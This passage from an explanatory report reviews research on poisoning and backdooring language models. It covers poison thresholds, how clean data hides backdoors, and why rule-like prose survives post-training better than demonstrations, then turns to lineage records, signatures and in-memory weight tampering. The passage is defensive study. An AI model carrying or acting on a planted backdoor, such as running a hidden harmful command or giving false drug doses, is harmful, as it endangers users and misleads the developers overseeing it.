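The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes as the dataset grows, provided the behaviour and the training settings stay the same.

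In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the data. They varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data independently across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, trying to plant a backdoor that made an agent take a hidden harmful action. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but its success rate showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, though, so the experiment is better evidence that a high share isn't enough than that a very low share would work.

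Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data but different random seeds ended with success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost equal, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the difference.

### How clean data can help a backdoor

Clean data can help hide a backdoor as well as weaken it, which the dilution argument overlooks. To stay hidden, a backdoored model has to behave normally when the trigger is absent, and it learns to do so from clean examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when clean examples at least equalled poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The other 20 had learned the harmful action without learning to limit it to the trigger,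 so ordinary testing would have exposed them.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report cases in which poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor by themselves but did so reliably once the researchers mixed them with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example in a dataset contains both a trigger and a bad answer, the model can't learn whether the bad answer goes with the trigger, the subject or the format. Clean examples with the same subject and format but no trigger show that it goes with the trigger. A reviewer therefore can't judge a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone, because the backdoor may appear only when the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

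### When the number matters and when the share does

A theory of poisoning should explain why extra clean data sometimes doesn't help. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study a simplified model in which each training example carries information about one of P features, or learnable regularities. If a share ε of the D examples is poisoned, each feature has (1 − ε)D/P clean examples on average.

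If D is much larger than P, every feature has plenty of clean examples. Poison also reaches every feature, but the clean examples outweigh it, so it shifts each feature by an amount proportional to ε and the resulting error is proportional to ε². If D/P is small, a typical feature has only a few clean examples. Most features receive no poison, but one that receives even a single poisoned example has too little clean data to correct it. The poisoned share ε then determines how many features are wrong rather than how wrong each one is, so the error is proportional to ε.

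These two rules hold when the influence of any one example is capped at a fixed level. If the trainer instead chooses the best cap for each level of poison, the effect of poison depends on how often extreme values occur in the data. In one simulated case, cutting the share of poison a hundredfold reduced the error a hundredfold when clean data was ample, but only tenfold when it was scarce.

A trigger is an extreme case of scarce clean data, because an attacker can choose one that clean text hardly ever contains. The planted documents are then nearly all the evidence a model has about the trigger, and adding a billion documents on other subjects does not change that. The poisoned share of the training data should matter more for a false claim about something that clean text covers heavily. If an attacker plants 250 pages with a wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller, the model also learns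 from every correct page about the same drug. This argument extends the theory, since Halder and colleagues measured the general loss of quality on clean text rather than the success of backdoors.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must change an input. For a network whose internal features stay fixed during training, the necessary strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the share of training data that is poisoned. A share 100 times smaller therefore requires a trigger 10 times stronger. For networks that learn their features from the data, as modern ones do, the exponent is −1/4, so the same reduction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. This makes the results of Souly and colleagues less surprising, but it doesn't yield a constant number of documents, because the theory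 concerns a single artificial neuron with unlimited data and measures poison only as a share.

The model-training experiment by Graf and colleagues is a rough test of poisoning with a planted claim instead of a trigger. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing short questions and answers that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Each run used 40 such texts, repeated until they made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. The researchers then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. For each pair of companies, they used 20 questions that had not appeared in training, and they compared the results with those of a clean model of the same size.

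Because the larger models trained on more text, the same share meant more poison. Multiplying each share by the size of the dataset gives the amount of poison, and allows a comparison between runs with similar amounts but different shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the promoted company, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
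| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In both comparisons, a tenfold difference in the poison's share of the training data made little difference to the result. The amount of poison predicted the result better, even though the web has plenty of text about aircraft makers. Perhaps the web has few direct comparisons between them of the kind the test asked for, so little of the clean data was relevant. However, the models also differed in size, and a larger model may have learned more from each poisoned token. The second comparison is also weaker evidence than the first because the shift levels off at around 20 points.

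### Does later training wash the poison out?

The argument that later training removes poison holds only if that training is clean, which a developer who buys examples from vendors can't take for granted. The training also has to act on the planted behaviour, since training that changes weights for other purposes may leave that behaviour in place. And it has to work in large models as well as small ones.

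Clean training weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their language-switching models on clean text, the attack's success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

They also simulated safety training, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the examples corrected almost exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what was planted would have such examples only by luck or because ordinary safety training already covers the behaviour. Earlier results by Zhang and co-workers fit this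 explanation. Post-training mostly removed backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, which safety training targets, while backdoors that produced gibberish tended to persist.

Experiments that planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and then trained the model further have had mixed results on whether the later training removes it. A hospital also trains an already backdoored model further when it downloads one as a base model and fine-tunes it.

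- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that renewed safety training cut a backdoor's success from 56% to 6% in one model with 4 billion parameters. In a model with 1 billion, success went from 84% to 86%.
- In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a standard backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A backdoor that the researchers had designed to last kept nearly all of its effect at every size.
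- *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) finds that clean training on examples greatly weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, but that reinforcement learning afterwards could preserve what was left or even strengthen it.
- *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests training meant to displace a backdoor that the defender can't identify. The defender installs a harmless backdoor of their own and later removes it. In 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest.

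Ordinary clean training may remove a backdoor, but a developer can't count on it. Deliberate removal worked better, at least on the backdoors in those 115 experiments.

### Planted preferences that faded in larger models

The two most relevant 2026 results on poisoning in pretraining point in opposite directions. In one, Graf and colleagues gave their poisoned models ordinary instruction training on clean safety and chat data, then measured the models' brand preferences again. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model's shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, about 40% of the original effect. Two larger models each kept less than 15%, with the shift falling from 20.7 points to 0.9 in the model with 709 million parameters and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the one with 1.3 billion.

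With smaller amounts of poison, the larger models kept slightly more of the shift, up to about a fifth, but much less than the smallest model. At the two largest sizes, every remaining shift was between 0.9 and 3.3 points. A test with 20 questions for each pair of companies can't reliably distinguish a shift that small from chance, so the preferences may have disappeared.

### An agent backdoor that grew stronger in larger models

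Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their agent backdoor. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text of a kind the target's computers would naturally contain, and it was much more effective. For the second, they ran each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times and counted a request as a success if the model produced the harmful command at least once. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times while the attacker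 needs only one success. They also report the success rate for a single attempt.

| Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range across three training runs | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

If attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds with probability p on each attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³². For the middle model, where p = 10.9%, that is about 97%, but the measured rate was 51.9%. Successes were evidently concentrated in certain requests and training runs, and many requests never produced the command in 32 attempts. The 32-attempt rate makes the attack look stronger than the single-attempt rate does, but both rise steeply with model size.

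The rare-string trigger was weaker but showed the same trend. The rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 2.1% to 4.0% and then 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

### Why a stated rule outlasted demonstrations

Hu and colleagues planted the same behaviour using two forms of poison: conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and ran the command, and ordinary prose that stated as a fact that the command belongs with the trigger. After all stages of post-training, the prose had a success rate of 92.7% in the largest model and the conversations had 3.2%, even though the conversations resemble what the agent will do in use.

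The proposed explanation is that demonstrations and stated rules teach the model different things. Demonstrations teach a pattern of response within a conversation, which post-training can overwrite because it consists largely of clean conversations. A stated rule becomes part of the model's general information about the world, and post-training is unlikely to contradict it. Post-training may even help the attacker by teaching the model to act on the information it has.

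The measurements at each stage fit this account. With the stated rule, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 30.2% after pretraining. It rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage, in which the model learned the format of an agent's conversations, so clean training in this case made the backdoor usable. The rate barely changed over the next two stages, at 91.3% and 92.7%. The researchers did not examine what the models had stored to test the explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

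The same thing could happen with a false rule about medicine. If a base model has learned from planted pages that a certain drug needs no dose reduction in kidney disease, fine-tuning on the hospital's forms and procedures will not correct that error. It will teach the model to give staff confident, well-organised answers, which may include the false rule.

### What could explain the disagreement

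The most important difference may be in what the two teams could measure. Graf and colleagues could detect a brand preference as soon as pretraining ended, so they could calculate how much of it remained after instruction training. Hu and colleagues had no comparable starting level because their models could not yet act as agents at that point. Between the first stage of post-training and the last, their models kept nearly the same share of their success rates at every size: 92%, 93% and 101%, in order of size. The larger models may therefore have initially learned the backdoor better, or become better able to act on it, rather than been more resistant to removal.

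The planted behaviours also differ in how closely the later training related to them. Brand preferences have no trigger, and ordinary chat data contains many balanced comparisons and cautious recommendations that could weaken them. Clean post-training data for an agent would rarely pair the trigger with a different response, and it would include a lot of practice at running commands, which the backdoor also needs. On this account, whether a planted behaviour survives depends on whether later training happens to contradict it.

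The form of the poison may also explain the difference in results. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 questions and answers, tens of thousands of times each for the largest model at the highest dose, while Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 different documents on many subjects and in many styles. A model that has seen a claim in only a few wordings may learn the wordings more than the claim, and later training may easily disturb what it learned. The question-and-answer form also resembles the demonstrations whose effects faded in Hu and colleagues' own experiment. But when Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked the texts as conversations, the larger models kept no more of the effect, so the labels do not explain the difference.

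Training budgets explain less than one might expect. Graf and colleagues used more data for larger models, so those models processed more poison, but they still kept less of its effect. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so their comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training a small model for unusually long.

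The model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so another possibility is that persistence first falls and then rises as models grow. Persistence was slightly higher in Graf and colleagues' largest model than in their second largest at all three doses, but the differences are too small to rely on. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had also found backdoors more persistent in larger models, though those backdoors were planted after pretraining. The results from fine-tuning show no consistent effect of size.

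A direct test would involve planting both the brand preferences and the agent rule in the same models, with equally varied documents, and measuring both after each stage of the same post-training. It would also need models larger than 4 billion parameters, because Hu and colleagues expect the danger at commercial scale to be at least as great as in their largest model but lacked the resources to check.

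## Data lineage: what records of origin can and cannot prove

Later training may leave poison in place, so a developer who discovers a poisoned source has to find every dataset and model built with material from it. Data lineage makes this search possible by recording the chain of sources a dataset derives from and what its makers did to the material at each step.

It helps to distinguish provenance from lineage, although many people use the terms interchangeably. Provenance covers where an item came from and who has held or changed it since. For the hospital group's public medical dataset, provenance would identify the university team that released the file and the site that hosts it, while lineage would identify the older question sets that the team merged to make it. The table adds three other records that a buyer might receive and mistake for lineage.

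| Record | Question it answers | What the hospital might learn about its public medical dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | Is the file unchanged since a given moment? | The download matches the file that the university team released |
| Provenance | Who made it, and who has held it since? | The team released it in 2025, and a public site hosts it |
| Data lineage | What did its makers build it from? | They merged a set of symptom questions with textbook exercises |
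| Licence record | What may people legally do with it? | Anyone may use it, including commercially |
| Dataset description | What does it contain, and what is it for? | It has 60,000 English questions about common conditions, for research |

None of these records shows whether the dataset is harmless. The hospital could hold accurate copies of all five records for a dataset that contains 90 planted question-and-answer pairs. A dataset description comes closest, since a careful one explains how the makers checked their data and which errors they know about, but the makers can't list poison they failed to notice.

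### Reconstructing lineage from documentation

Developers seldom write post-training datasets from scratch. They usually merge, filter or reword existing ones, or have a stronger model write new answers to their questions. Dataset descriptions often mention these sources in passing, and *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used such mentions to work out which datasets descend from which.

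The study defines lineage as a directed graph, G = (V, E). V is the set of datasets, and E contains an arrow from u to v whenever dataset u contributed to dataset v. To build the graph, the researchers started from 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face and put each through the same procedure:

1. AI agents collected the dataset's description page and the papers, code repositories and blog posts connected with it.
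2. Other agents extracted the dataset's sources from these documents, along with the method of derivation, a confidence score and the supporting evidence. Their instructions were to leave out datasets that appeared only as tests or comparisons.
3. A further agent merged duplicate findings, matched informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and discarded impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset it supposedly fed. Human experts reviewed the low-confidence findings.
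4. Every newly found source went through the same steps, until the trail ended at a dataset with no identifiable sources or one released before 2020.

The finished graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. General-purpose datasets average only 1.05 steps deep, while mathematics datasets average 2.92, and the deepest dataset, OmniThought, is nine steps deep. A few datasets are ancestors of many others. Nineteen datasets draw directly on one collection of competition mathematics problems, and 14 draw directly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so poison in either would have spread unusually widely.

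The graph also showed overlaps that developers had apparently missed. Open-instruct-v1 includes an older dataset called self_instruct directly, and again through Alpaca, which derives from it. As a result, 46.48% of the entries in Open-instruct-v1 are redundant. Redundancy exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets. Such overlaps help an attacker, because a poisoned example that arrives by two routes appears twice unless somebody removes duplicates.

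### How much derivation is undocumented?

Li and colleagues describe the connections between datasets as "largely undocumented", but they give no figure, and their method could not produce one. It relies on documentation, so it misses any source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide. Most of the 971 links were disclosed somewhere, though often in a blog post or a paper's appendix where a downloader would be unlikely to look.

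The search found no source for 212 of the 430 datasets, which gives a rough indication of how much could be missing. Some of these are original work, and some are old datasets where the search was designed to stop. Others may derive from sources their makers never disclosed, and they look the same as original work in the graph.

The links that do appear may also contain mistakes. The study does not report an error rate for the finished graph. When a dataset's makers wrote only that it was "based on" another, the agents had to guess how it was derived or record it as direct copying.

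### Leaked test questions

Li and colleagues then used the graph to trace benchmark questions that had leaked into training data. A benchmark is a set of questions for testing models, and its scores lose their value if such leaks occur. The researchers searched training datasets for exact copies of questions from five benchmarks and reported leaks in 19 datasets, but their detailed results list 19 dataset-benchmark pairs involving 15 different datasets.

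The clearest example of accidental inheritance is the mathematics dataset Caco-1.3M. Its makers never added the benchmark Omni-MATH to it, but it contains 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 questions (37.95%). These questions came from two datasets that had added Omni-MATH directly and contained 79.48% and 57.97% of it.

Where the study records only one path between two datasets, its counts also show how many leaked questions survived each step.

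| Benchmark | Step from one dataset to the next | Leaked questions before | Leaked questions after | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | Open-Platypus to OpenHermes-2.5 | 564 | 498 | 88% |
| TheoremQA | OpenHermes-2.5 to AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 498 | 371 | 74% |
| TheoremQA | MathInstruct to OpenThoughts2-1M | 535 | 71 | 13% |
| SciBench | Open-Platypus to OpenHermes-2.5 | 526 | 456 | 87% |

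The survival rates vary so much that a path in the graph shows only that material could have travelled, and someone still has to check whether it did. The recorded path from TheoremQA runs through OpenHermes-2.5 and then through three more datasets in sequence, ending with ScaleDiff-Math, but the study lists no measured leak for any of those three.

In one case, the counts don't fit the graph. Both recorded paths from Omni-MATH to the dataset Fast-Math-R1-SFT pass through Light-R1-SFTData, which contains 122 Omni-MATH questions, but Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214. At least 92 questions must have come by a path missing from the graph, or have been in Light-R1-SFTData in a different version or format that an exact-match search missed.

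### Would poison travel the same way?

Poisoned examples can spread the same way leaked questions do, through developers who copy a dataset without knowing everything in it. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled still contained 371 questions from TheoremQA after three rounds of copying, which is more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples Souly and colleagues needed to plant their language-switching backdoor during fine-tuning.

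It is less certain that poison would still work in a derived dataset. Li and colleagues matched only the questions and ignored the answers, where much of the poison would be. Developers often derive datasets by distillation, in which they keep the old questions and have a stronger model write new answers. A leaked question survives this step, but if an attacker has put a trigger in the question and the harmful behaviour in the answer, distillation keeps the trigger and discards the behaviour.

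Exact matching misses questions that developers have reworded, so the true number of leaks is probably higher than the study found. Rewording would destroy most triggers, but about two thirds of the planted claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment survived it. A false statement about a drug could therefore spread further than an exact search would suggest, unless a later step replaces the text containing it.

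Filters may also treat leaked benchmark questions and poison differently. Many developers search for known benchmark questions and delete them, which they can't do with poison that nobody has identified. But developers also look for difficult, well-written problems, and benchmarks consist mostly of these, so leaked questions may pass quality filters more easily than clumsy poison would.

The leaks are therefore good evidence that unvetted material can pass through several teams' datasets, but weak evidence about how much of a particular poison would arrive intact. A more direct test would be to add harmless examples with marked questions and marked answers to a dataset, then count how many of each appear in datasets derived from it.

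### A derivation graph for the hospital

The hospital's lineage might look like this, with each arrow running from a source to something that people made from it:

```
                                      ┌─> triage dataset ─> triage model
forum archive ─┬─> symptom questions ─┴─> medical dataset ─┐
               │   vendor's pairs ─────────────────────────┼─> training set ─┐
               │   teacher model ─> teacher's examples ────┘                 ├─> assistant
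               └─> web crawl ─> base model ──────────────────────────────────┘
```

The forum archive is a collection of public posts about health, and the triage model is a second system that the hospital runs in its emergency department. Suppose a moderator discovers in June that somebody has been adding posts with false doses to the archive since March. The hospital's team can use the graph to respond as follows.

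1. It marks the archive as affected, then everything that an arrow from the archive leads to, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. This gives eight possibly affected items, including both of the hospital's models.
2. It compares dates. If the makers of the symptom questions copied the archive in January, before the first false post, everything that descends from the archive only through those questions is clear. The list shrinks from eight items to three: the web crawl, the base model and the assistant.
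3. It searches the remaining datasets for the false posts, or asks whoever holds those datasets to do so, because a filter may have removed them.
4. It replaces or retrains the models whose data did contain them, and tests the results for the false doses.

The graph can also prevent an incomplete repair. If the symptom questions were copied in April instead, the poison may have reached the assistant through both the medical dataset and the base model. A team that knew only about the dataset might clean it and retrain the assistant, but leave the same false doses in the base model.

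An engineer can also follow the same graph backward when the first sign of trouble is a bad answer. If the assistant gives a false dose, the engineer can check its nine ancestors one by one and skip the triage dataset, which is not one of them. Cesarano and Monperrus use "traceability" to mean the ability to list and verify both the ancestors and the descendants of any item.

A team without lineage has much worse options. It can search all its data for the false posts, but it will miss reworded copies and can't search the base model's training data. It can ask its suppliers, who may not know. It can test every model for the false doses, though this would not work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Otherwise it has to retire everything that might be affected, or accept the risk.

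The makers of image generators faced this recall problem in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion image links and captions. This was not poisoning, as far as anyone knows, but the Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this because no software connected LAION-5B to the models built from it.

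### How hashes, signatures and signed training records work

Lineage is only as reliable as the records behind it, which anyone could alter or invent. One cryptographic protection for these records is the hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. After downloading the medical dataset, the hospital can calculate its hash and compare it with the one the university team published.

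An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature closes that gap. The university team has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. It calculates

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

and publishes the signature with the file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to this exact file and that only the private key could have produced it. The hospital still needs to get the genuine public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, and the check is worthless if the attacker has stolen the private key.

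A signed training record, or attestation, applies the same method to a process. It is a signed statement that a certain procedure took certain inputs, each identified by its hash, and produced a certain output. The usual starting points are two frameworks from ordinary software. In-toto provides signed records of individual steps, and SLSA defines levels of assurance for how well an organisation protects the whole process. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, both frameworks assume that each output has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. But a fine-tuned model has at least two parents, the base model and the dataset, and two training runs with identical inputs produce different weights.

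An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software in a finished system. For the hospital's assistant, it would include the base model, the medical dataset, the vendor's pairs and the teacher's examples, preferably with versions and hashes. It wouldn't normally include the forum archive, which is only an indirect source. The hospital could learn about the archive only if the makers of the medical dataset and the symptom questions also published lists, and if all the lists used the same identifiers. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly criticize current proposals for documenting individual items without connecting them into a graph.

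### Standards exist, but adoption lags

The formats are no longer the main obstacle. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two leading formats for software bills of materials, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a specification for signing all of a model's files together.

Some organisations that could use these tools appear not to. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and co-workers, which found that provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely cryptographically signed. That study predates the model-signing specification, so signing may have become more common since. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that model-sharing platforms enforce signing, because signatures protect few people while signing is optional.

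Buyers also know little about their own supply chains. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford University research centre, reports that 78% of participants in a workshop said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the percentage is a rough indication at best. But people who attend a workshop on AI supply chains probably pay more attention to the subject than most, so the average organisation may well have less visibility.

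### Data that was poisoned before anyone signed it

Suppose somebody slipped false answers into the symptom questions a week before the maintainers first signed the file. Every later hash and signature check would succeed because the maintainers signed the poisoned version. An integrity check only compares a file with its state at an earlier moment, so it can't detect poisoning that happened before then. The hashes now published with link-based image datasets have the same limitation. They can reveal that an image changed after the maintainer downloaded it, but not that it was already bad.

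If contributors sign their own entries as they write them, an intruder who later breaks into the maintainers' storage can't alter those entries without detection. Signing doesn't protect against a dishonest contributor, who would sign the poisoned entries.

The same problem occurs at the end of training. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model. The cluster's own software then signs the training record, and the record passes every check. A sceptic could check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes, but honestly retraining a model produces different weights anyway, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Buyers who rely on signed records therefore have to trust whoever controls the signing process instead of the model itself.

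Attackers have already exploited this weakness in ordinary software. Early in 2026, they compromised the automated release process of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting applications to AI models, and published a malicious version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the case as an example of how a compromised release process can put valid signatures on malicious output.

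One proposal is to divide model production into smaller steps and check each in the strictest way available. Filtering a dataset or converting a model file gives the same result each time, so an outsider can repeat these steps and compare hashes. Only the training run then depends on a signature. Another proposal is to work out how much untampered runs normally differ and check whether a new model falls within that range. This might detect gross tampering, but a backdoor that barely affects ordinary behaviour could easily stay within the range.

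### An accurate record of a bad source

In the second case, nobody has tampered with anything. The makers of the symptom questions record that they took material from the forum archive on 4 April, and sign the record. The archive contained false doses on that date. The lineage is complete and correct, but the hospital's assistant still learns the false doses.

Such a record can still help the hospital before anyone discovers the poison. If it shows that a medical dataset draws on a forum where anyone can post, a reviewer has reason to read more of the entries than if the data came from a textbook. But the record only helps reviewers find the riskier sources, and it takes a pharmacist's review or some other independent check to establish whether the doses are right.

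The record is most useful after the discovery, when the hospital can use it to identify which dataset and version to examine. But it helps only if the dataset's makers recorded its origins honestly. Someone who creates a poisoned dataset can omit suspicious sources or invent respectable ones, then sign the result with a valid key. The signature proves who made the claim about the dataset's origins, but not that the claim is true, which is why *Tracing the Roots* can't recover a concealed source.

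### Weights altered after every check has passed

Integrity checks on a model usually run when somebody downloads or loads the file. The computer then copies the weights into memory and works from that copy, sometimes for weeks. If an attacker changes the copy in memory, the file on disk still matches its hash.

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a demonstration of such an attack, carried out with the chip company Nvidia. The report behind it, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), calls the difference between the verified file and the running model an "integrity gap". Anything with enough control over the machine, including firmware (the software built into hardware components), can alter the running model after verification. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core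 infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) also lists memory controllers and management processors among the parts that control a running model, but identifies the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

The Chinese-language news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes one demonstration in which a model with altered weights advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. In another, the researchers remotely raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Eclypsium told reporters that such attacks take less than a minute, go unnoticed by users and are not limited to Nvidia's hardware.

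How worried a hospital should be depends on how hard it is for an attacker to gain that much control. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Both companies may be right, since the protections have to be switched on and may fail if the attacker controls the component that enforces them. Eclypsium sells firmware security and so benefits from alarm about firmware, although two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings. An intruder with such deep access to a hospital's server could also do simpler things, such as steal patient records. Altering weights would appeal mainly to someone who wanted the assistant to give bad advice unnoticed for a long time.

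Restarting the model from its original file would restore the correct weights, but compromised firmware could change them again. Checking the weights in memory might not reveal the change, because an attacker who controls the machine could show the checking program the original weights. A better approach is to have a protected part of the hardware measure the machine's firmware and software and sign the result. An outside computer can then withhold the model if the result differs from what is expected. Cesarano and Monperrus consider such hardware-based attestation promising but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. The hospital would need it on the machine that runs the assistant, which is a far smaller job.

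Some attacks on a running system do not require control of the hardware. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a software flaw, since patched, that let researchers reach Ollama, a program for running models locally, and persistently change a model's behaviour. Repeating the integrity check at regular intervals would reveal such a change if it altered a stored file, but not if it altered only memory.

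Lineage records are of little use against this kind of tampering because the harmful change does not come from the data. An investigator could trace all nine of the assistant's ancestors and find nothing wrong. A good first step is to run the verified file on a separate, trusted machine with the same questions and settings. If the false answers disappear, the cause is probably the original machine or its configuration rather than the training data.

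### Is full lineage possible at web scale?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that complete lineage is impractical for pretraining data. A web dataset contains billions of documents, most by people developers cannot identify. A page may quote another page that copied a third, and no crawler can trace the text back to its first author. Even *Tracing the Roots*, which covered only a few hundred datasets, needed AI agents and human reviewers to interpret the documentation. Its graph lists 111 direct sources for FineWeb. These are probably separate crawls, each with an enormous number of pages, so the links would not help anyone find a poisoned page.

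Commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers may treat their training procedures as trade secrets, have licences that forbid them to disclose data, or fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits.

The objection is convincing against tracing every sentence to its author, but a recall requires much less. The developer needs to know the address from which it took each document, when it took it, and which training runs used it. An address, a date and a hash fit in about 200 bytes, so the records for ten billion documents would take up

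10,000,000,000 × 200 bytes = 2 terabytes

which fits on a single hard drive. A crawler already has this information when it collects a page, and the developer mainly has to avoid discarding it during curation. If a language model rewrites the page, the new version can keep the old identifier.

Deduplication can leave gaps in records of origin. Suppose 40 sites carry the same false article and the developer keeps one copy. If the record includes only that copy's address, a later search for any of the other 39 sites will find nothing, even though their text is in the training set. The developer would have to store all 40 addresses, or at least a shared identifier for the group.

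Developers can also keep records without publishing them, which makes secrecy less of an obstacle. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that confirm one fact about a model's ancestry and reveal nothing else. The hospital could ask its base model's developer whether the training data included pages from the forum after March, and receive a signed yes or no. The developer might still lie or refuse to answer, and it has little commercial reason to volunteer bad news, though contracts or legal duties could change that.

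Correcting a model is harder than confirming that it was trained on the false posts. Deleting the posts from a dataset takes minutes, but removing what the model learned from them may require another pretraining run, which a developer is unlikely to pay for because of a few hundred pages. Lineage records would at least let the developer tell customers exactly which subject was affected, so the hospital could test its assistant on those drugs and correct the doses through further fine-tuning. Post-training datasets are smaller and retraining on them is much cheaper, so a team can act on every affected item.

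## Vendor controls: what buyers of data, labels and models check

The hospital group can learn from lineage records which vendor supplied its question-and-answer pairs, but not whether that vendor deserved its trust. To judge that, it needs vendor controls, the checks a buyer makes on a supplier before, during and after a purchase. Before signing a contract, the group might ask how the vendor recruits its writers. As the pairs arrive, a pharmacist might read a sample of each delivery. After the purchase, the group still needs to hear about any break-in that could have affected the data.

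These checks cover three separate properties of a supplier. Security is its ability to keep outsiders from reading or changing its data. Quality is whether the work is correct and matches the order. Honesty is whether the supplier and its workers are trying to deliver what the buyer asked for. A supplier can do well on two and fail on the third. An audit of passwords and firewalls can't detect a writer with a valid login who is inserting false doses. Even if a pharmacist finds every sampled answer correct, the supplier's firewall may still be weak.

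### Who does the work

Labels come from people who tag images, rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature to provide expert answers, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

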